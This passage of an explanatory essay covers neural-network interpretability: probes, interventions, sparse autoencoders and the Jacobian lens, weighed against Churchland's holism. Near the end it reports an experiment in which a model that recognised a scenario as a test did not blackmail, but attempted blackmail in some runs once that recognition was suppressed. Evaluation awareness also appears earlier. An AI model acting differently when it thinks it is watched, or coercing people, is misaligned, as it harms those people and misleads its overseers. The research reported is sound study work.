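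They also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a unit's activation rose. This held for 27 per cent of word-unit pairs in the novels and 23 per cent in one set of Wikipedia passages, but only 5.9 per cent showed the same trend in both. If the trends in the two collections were unrelated, we would expect about 3 per cent. Some directions therefore keep their meaning across kinds of text, but most of these trends are specific to one kind.

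Probes can also succeed on one dataset and fail on another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested directions meant to detect whether a model thinks it is being tested. Each direction's score is the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. One direction scored 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems, which would have looked like a great success on its own, but it scored below 0.5 on a set of ordinary chatbot conversations, and its median across four datasets was 0.485.

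### Properties that take up little space

Researchers can also overlook information that a network relies on. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 ones and zeros. Each network had to report an easy property, the value of one particular entry, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

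The two properties had equal roles in the output, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy one accounted for over half of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations and the hard one for about 5 per cent. A plot of the two directions of greatest variance showed two neat clusters that depended only on the easy property. When the researchers discarded everything outside those two directions, the network's output remained perfectly accurate for the easy property but fell to chance for the hard one.

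The gap is smaller when measured as distance rather than variance. If a property holds for half the inputs, the variance it contributes is a quarter of the squared distance between the average vectors with and without it, so a tenfold difference in variance is only about a threefold difference in distance. But the effect is large enough to distort comparisons between networks. Under a distance-based measure like Laakso and Cottrell's, a network that had learned both properties looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy property and very different from one that had learned only the hard one.

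Part of the gap arose because the network learned the easy property first, and it narrowed when the researchers taught the hard one first. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a complicated property in several ways, which spread it over different directions. The bias also depends on a network's design. In one type of image classifier, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although the classifier learned colour faster.

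As with the rescaled word vectors, two networks can give the same answers and still have somewhat different concepts by Churchland's standard. Here, learning the two properties in a different order can be enough to cause the difference.

*Representation biases* uses encryption as a more extreme case. Some codes let a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. For example, we could hide 3 by adding 58 and 4 by adding 71. A computer that receives only 61 and 75 can add them to get 136, and someone who knows 58 and 71 can subtract their sum, 129, to get 7. Nothing suggests that ordinary training produces such codes, but the example shows that a failed probe doesn't prove a network lacks the information.

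### Same picture, different insides

A probe can also succeed equally well on two networks that are organised differently. Suppose two networks receive a point's position x along a line and must output twice its distance from zero. Network A has one hidden unit, which computes the distance, |x|, and the output doubles it. Network B has one unit that is active only to the right of zero and another active only to the left, and the output doubles each. The outputs are identical, and a linear probe reads the distance perfectly from either network. If further training changes one output weight from 2 to 3, network A's output becomes three times the distance everywhere, but network B's changes on only one side of zero.

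Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, use "fractured" to describe arrangements like network B's, in which separate pieces handle the same regularity. They add that such pieces tend to become entangled with others that should be independent. Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. A small network produced each picture by taking the position of a dot and returning its colour. Kumar and colleagues took the network for a picture of a skull, copied its design with new random weights, and trained the copy in the conventional way to produce the same colours.

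The bred network and its trained copy draw skulls that look identical. Each hidden unit has an activation for every dot, so its activations also form a picture. In the bred network, these pictures are symmetrical from the early layers on, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, they are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing single weights in the bred network made the skull wink or changed the height of its mouth, while changes in the copy produced meaningless distortions.

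The copy also looked disordered when Kumar and colleagues examined the directions of greatest variance and changed the weights in random directions. Concepts need not line up with single units, so one could object that the copy is just as orderly along other directions. These tests answer the simplest version of that objection, but every network in the comparison draws only one picture.

The evidence from large models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that the 2020 model GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. They expect such errors to fade in larger models even if the fractures remain, which makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour alone. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) examines the internals of language models and finds that they often encode the same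 fact separately for different tasks. Removing what a model used for one kind of question worsened its answers to some other kinds but not all.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to make networks more orderly by training a second network to compress the first one's activations and rewarding the first for activations that were easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly was visibly more regular internally and produced nearly the same output. On a modular arithmetic problem, networks trained with the method typically needed only about a twelfth as much training before they could solve new cases. This suggests that orderly activations help learning, although arithmetic with 97 numbers is much simpler than language.

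### What interventions add

Interventions can show that a network uses a property that a plot of its activations would miss. In their study of easy and hard properties, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with and without each property, then added or subtracted it. This could reverse the network's answer about either property for every input, and it left the answer about the other property unchanged unless the change was extremely large. The hard property needed a smaller change, as we would expect from the smaller distance between activations with and without it. So the network used both directions, regardless of how much of the variance each explained.

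But an edited activation vector may be one that no input would produce. If we add 1 to units 1 and 2 of the toy network's vector for saw and subtract 1 from unit 3, we get (1.2, 1.1, −0.3). The network outputs "fruit", but if its units turn negative totals into zero, unit 3 could never be −0.3. In a larger network, later layers might process such a vector in ways they don't process normal ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three popular methods, including the averaged differences that Feng and Steinhardt used to swap binding tags. All three produced activations that differed more from natural ones than natural ones differ from each other, even when the behaviour changed as intended. Such results can still be right, because later layers may ignore the unnatural part, but researchers have to check.

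*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that an intervention can also work through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose a layer has three units, and the next layer adds unit 3 to twice unit 2 and signals "fruit" when the total reaches 1. Fruits produce (1, 0, 1) and tools produce (0, 0, 0). Unit 1 distinguishes fruits from tools, but the next layer doesn't use it. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0, so the network relies entirely on unit 3.

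A researcher now tests the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. She takes a tool's vector and replaces its position along that direction with a fruit's. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as for a fruit. Unit 1 makes the direction work as a probe and unit 2 makes it work as an intervention, but the network never uses the direction. One warning sign is that swapping either unit alone does nothing. A check for unnatural activations would also catch this case, because no natural input gives unit 2 a value of 0.5.

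In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attribute the illusions Makelov et al. found in practice to how the experiments trained and evaluated the interventions. The three-unit example doesn't depend on how often illusions occur in practice, because it shows only that a successful intervention doesn't establish which route the network normally takes.

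### What each kind of evidence supports

We can put these kinds of evidence in order, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

1. A simple probe predicts the property on new inputs of the same kind. We can then say that the layer contains information about the property for such inputs. GPT-2's circle of weekdays supports no more than this for calendar sums, which the model can't do.

2. The probe does clearly better than it would with an untrained network or random labels, and it keeps working on other kinds of input. We can then say that training led the network to encode the property, and that the reading isn't peculiar to one dataset.

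3. Changing the activations changes the output as predicted and leaves unrelated answers alone, while the edited vectors stay within the natural range and act through the usual route. We can then say that the network uses this state for this task.

4. The same state serves the other tasks that involve the property, and what the network learns in one carries over to the rest. We can then speak of one concept rather than several pieces with one name. Othello-GPT's board is doubtful here, because similar networks mostly failed to generalise from the board when Vafa and colleagues trained them on something new.

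5. The state helps the network succeed because it matches the thing itself. We can then say that the network represents that thing. Othello-GPT meets this condition for legal moves, since edits that break the match with the real board lead it to illegal ones, so a network can reach this step without clearly passing the one before. For a language model, the evidence has to come from cases where the facts and the usual way of writing about them differ, as they would if Poland moved its capital.

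## Do sparse autoencoders recover a network's own concepts?

Probes and concept activation vectors start from a concept that someone has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of features from the activations alone, and researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for. Many hoped that the dictionary would list the network's own concepts, including some that nobody had thought of.

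### More properties than units

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so the units are a poor list of the network's concepts. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer encodes more properties than it has units by using overlapping directions, one for each property.

Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations can be negative, and encodes whether a passage is in French, is about cooking, or contains computer code. French adds the vector (1, 0), cooking adds (−0.5, 0.87) and code adds (−0.5, −0.87), so the three directions are 120 degrees apart. Unit 1 rises for French and falls for the other two properties, and unit 2 rises for cooking and falls for code, so neither unit represents a single property. If a passage has just one of the properties, it is easy to tell which one from the vector, but a passage with all three produces (0, 0), the same as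 a passage with none.

Superposition works only if few properties are present at once. Heap, Lawson and colleagues argue in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that language probably meets this condition, since a concept like "serendipitous" rarely comes up. Board games may not meet it, because a useful concept such as a knight fork in chess isn't necessarily rare.

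### One vector as a sum of features

A sparse autoencoder has one hidden layer, usually with many more units than the layer it reads. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its two steps as

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where x is the activation vector, f lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ sets many of the entries in f to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

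L = |x − x̂|² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the simplest design, S(f) is the sum of the entries in f, and λ is the weight on that sum.

Suppose a French passage produces the vector (2, 0). We use the three directions above for both W₁ and W₂ and set the constants to zero. The dot products of (2, 0) with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. If σ turns negative values into zero, f is (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. Because the three directions add up to zero, three parts French, one part cooking and one part code also give (2, 0). With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first description and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the first.

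The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strength of the features it finds. For example, lowering the French entry from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Newer designs avoid this. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest entries and needs no penalty, while a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and sets anything below it to zero.

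All these designs assume that an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, each present in any positive amount. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts this with treating concepts as points, where an activation vector is a blend of a few landmarks, much like prototypes, and must lie between them. Churchland's maps differ from both, because on his view no direction or landmark has content apart from its relations to the rest of the space. Researchers, however, usually label a dictionary's features one at a time, from the inputs that activate each.

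### Concepts of a certain shape

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each kind of autoencoder finds only concepts of the shape it assumes. In the simplest design and in JumpReLU, a feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. TopK keeps only the most strongly activated features, and each feature is active in wedges that widen outwards from the origin.

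Hindupur and colleagues trained autoencoders on clusters of points in a plane, some of them closer to the origin than others. They scored features with

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the points activating a feature that belong to the cluster, and R is the share of the cluster's points that activate it. For a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, the two designs with flat boundaries reached a perfect 1. For a cluster that no line could separate, they never exceeded 0.5, which is what a feature would score if it responded to the whole cluster and to two others of the same size.

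TopK has a different weakness because it uses the same k for every input, and no single value suits both a concept that occupies few dimensions and one that occupies many. In another test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues then built an autoencoder called SpaDE, which measures distances to learned prototypes and converts them into weights that add up to 1. With only two prototypes, p and q, the weight on p is

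½(1 + s|x − q|² − s|x − p|²)

cut off at 0 and 1, where s is a constant. If s is 1 and we use the fruit and tool prototypes from the toy network, the apple gets a weight of 1 for fruit, while the tomato gets about 0.65 for fruit and 0.35 for tools. The design therefore allows for typicality, which a direction does not.

SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. On the activations of an image model, it also had the most specific features for all ten kinds of picture tested, with perfect scores for a few, such as the French horn. These categories exclude one another, but other concepts can overlap. A passage can be fully French and fully about cooking, yet because SpaDE's weights add up to 1, giving more weight to one concept leaves less for the other. Hindupur and colleagues' results suggest that prototypes suit some concepts and directions suit others, so a researcher who uses only one design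 will miss concepts that another would find. They do not claim that SpaDE is the best design in general.

### How finely should a dictionary divide things?

Researchers also have to choose the number of features. Leask and colleagues describe a small dictionary with one feature for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary split that feature into three, including one for the letters and one for the digits. A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of a general one's cases. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words starting with L that may stay inactive at "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. Anyone who interpreted the general feature as a concept of words starting with L would find unexplained exceptions.

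Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved. In the 1,536-feature dictionary, 657 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the 768-feature one. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had lacked some information entirely.

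Larger dictionaries have a different fault, which is that they can replace reusable parts with whole combinations. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square as blue plus square, while one with nine can give every coloured shape its own feature. If the blue and square directions are perpendicular and each has length 1, the penalty is 2λ for the first description and only √2λ, about 1.41λ, for the second. The penalty therefore favours the second description, even though we expect concepts to combine.

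Leask and colleagues tested whether a sparse autoencoder's features can be broken into smaller parts by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It represented each direction as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 features. The parts of the Albert Einstein direction included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time. However, the second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found don't fully account for many of the features.

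Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and did not test very large dictionaries.

### Do two training runs agree?

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder weights. Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on a layer of the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their features, while two with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent.

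Across nine sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features were hard to interpret, but some had a clear meaning, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains only one autoencoder will therefore miss meaningful features that another run would have found.

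Part of the instability comes from the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the entries agreed more across random seeds than TopK ones did. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also describes its training as robust across two random seeds. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

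Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence of sparse autoencoders in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new training run, and found that the stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable features contributed little individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms, but groups of them often reflected a low-dimensional subspace that did reappear.

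The earlier example with two units shows how this can happen. Suppose activation vectors are spread evenly around a plane. One run covers the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other run, so the cosine is 0.5 and none count as shared. But either set can reconstruct every point in the plane, so the network's activations don't determine which three directions a training run finds.

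### Plausible features from untrained networks

An interpretable feature might also reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had randomized. A language model then described what activated each feature, and they tested whether the description distinguished words correctly marked as activating it from words incorrectly marked. In many settings, features from the randomized copies scored about as well as those from the trained models, particularly in the larger models. Scores were close to chance in a control where every occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

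One possible reason is that random layers preserve superposition already present in their inputs. If an input vector x is a sum of a few directions, we can write x = Dz, where z is a list with few active entries and D contains the directions. Multiplying by a random weight table W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z has not, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover it.

The trained models had more sophisticated features than the random copies. Their features became less tied to individual words in later layers, while the random copies' features continued to respond to one or a few words at every depth. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average interpretability score isn't evidence of learned concepts, not that autoencoders fail on trained models. Researchers compare probes with untrained networks for the same reason.

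When researchers can already label a concept, a simple probe is the obvious alternative to a dictionary. A probe for words starting with L would have "lion" among its training examples, so absorption would not make it miss that word. Dictionary features are trained to help reconstruct whole activation vectors, and this training does not reward matching the categories people use. Dictionaries have a clearer advantage when nobody knows which labels to try.

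### Finding and steering

Dictionaries have revealed many features that few researchers would have thought to probe for. Hindupur and colleagues mention language-model features for sycophantic phrases, image-model features for the shadows of dogs, and protein-model features that correlate with binding sites. Engels and colleagues also used a dictionary to find their circles of weekdays.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations, but successful steering doesn't show that the direction is one of the network's basic units. Two sets of three directions that cover the same plane could steer the network equally well, and neither would be uniquely correct. Paulo and Belrose therefore call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space".

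### A dictionary of words a model might say

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which builds a dictionary in a different way. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who doesn't notice her brain adjusting her posture but can describe an image that comes to mind.

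The method, called the Jacobian lens, starts with a small change to the activation vector h at one word. The researchers calculate how this would change the final layer's vectors there and at later words, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a table J for each layer. If U contains the vectors with which the model scores its vocabulary, then

UJh

approximates how strongly h disposes the model to say each word, now or later. Each row of UJ is a direction for one word in the vocabulary. These directions therefore come with names, based on what the model might say and not on the inputs that activate them. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the vectors that are sums of a few such directions, usually no more than 25.

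They tested the directions on Anthropic's Claude models. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appeared in the lens readout, though not in the prompt or the answer. Exchanging the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the intended answer in 54 per cent of trials for the smallest model and 70 per cent for the two larger ones.

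A single direction can also serve several tasks. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed the capital, language and continent that the model named. But such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 at double strength. They worked poorly for numbers.

The researchers also split the model's overall vector for a concept into its J-space part, which accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to make it name a different one. They scaled both kinds of change to the same size. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainders. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct as much variance as possible could therefore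 devote most of its dictionary to information the model cannot readily report. Only a small fraction of the autoencoder features the researchers examined aligned with the J-space, and the rest mainly represented syntax and bookkeeping.

Another experiment resembles the case of the English speakers who can hear the boundary between /r/ and /l/ without having a concept of either sound. After a model had read a Spanish passage, researchers swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". When questioned, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Its ability to process Spanish was therefore partly separate from the representation it used to answer questions about Spanish, and only that representation seems able to take part in a thought.

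The lens can also reveal unexpected content. In a test that gave a model a chance to blackmail someone, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 responses.

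The method covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, it approximates the later layers with one average, and its readouts are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network. Because it selects directions for their effect on the words the model outputs, some connection with verbal reports is built in, so the results for unspoken steps such as "spider" are stronger evidence. Outsiders have begun to examine the method. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss findings that Anthropic added partly in response to their questions, and *J-Space*, an independent explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model.

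### Does holism predict the failures?

On Churchland's view, a point has content only through its position relative to other points. A holist therefore has no reason to expect a unique list of features, since different lists could describe the same space, as two guides can describe the same streets using different landmarks. Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that parts of the space reappear when individual features don't fits this view well.

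A list of features can leave out how the things it represents are related, as the coloured shapes show. With six features, a blue square and a blue circle both activate the blue feature. With nine, each activates only its own feature, so the list doesn't show that they have the same colour. The angles between the directions still contain that information, because the blue square's direction is 60 degrees from the blue circle's but 90 degrees from the red circle's. Any dictionary that reconstructs activation vectors accurately preserves the distances between them, so two dictionaries with different features can still preserve the same map of distances.

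This agreement is weak evidence for holism, because accurate reconstruction guarantees it even if distances have nothing to do with meaning. The failures also have other explanations. The network in the example had six independent properties, yet the penalty still favoured nine features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to a loss function with many local optima, meaning dictionaries that training can't improve by small adjustments. Holism doesn't explain why TopK is less stable than older designs.

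The successes are harder for a holist to explain. Stable features carry most of the useful information, and swapping the "France" direction for the "China" direction can correctly change several answers while the rest of the activation vector stays the same. Churchland could reply that the swap exchanges one place in a system of countries for another. But the Jacobian lens identifies these directions by their effects on later layers, without measuring the distances between them. This suggests that a direction's content depends on what the network does with it, which is closer to a theory of inferential role than to Churchland's theory.

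Untrained networks raise a similar problem. Their activation vectors also lie at definite distances from one another, so if a vector's position were enough to give it content, a network could have concepts before it had learned anything.

A better test of holism would examine the planes in activation space that reappear across runs. Researchers could move activation vectors gradually through one of these planes and watch the output, as Gupta and colleagues did with the weekdays. If the output changed steadily in every direction, the plane would have no natural features, and any set of directions in a dictionary would be arbitrary. If the output changed in steps around particular directions, those directions would be the network's own, and a better autoencoder might recover them.
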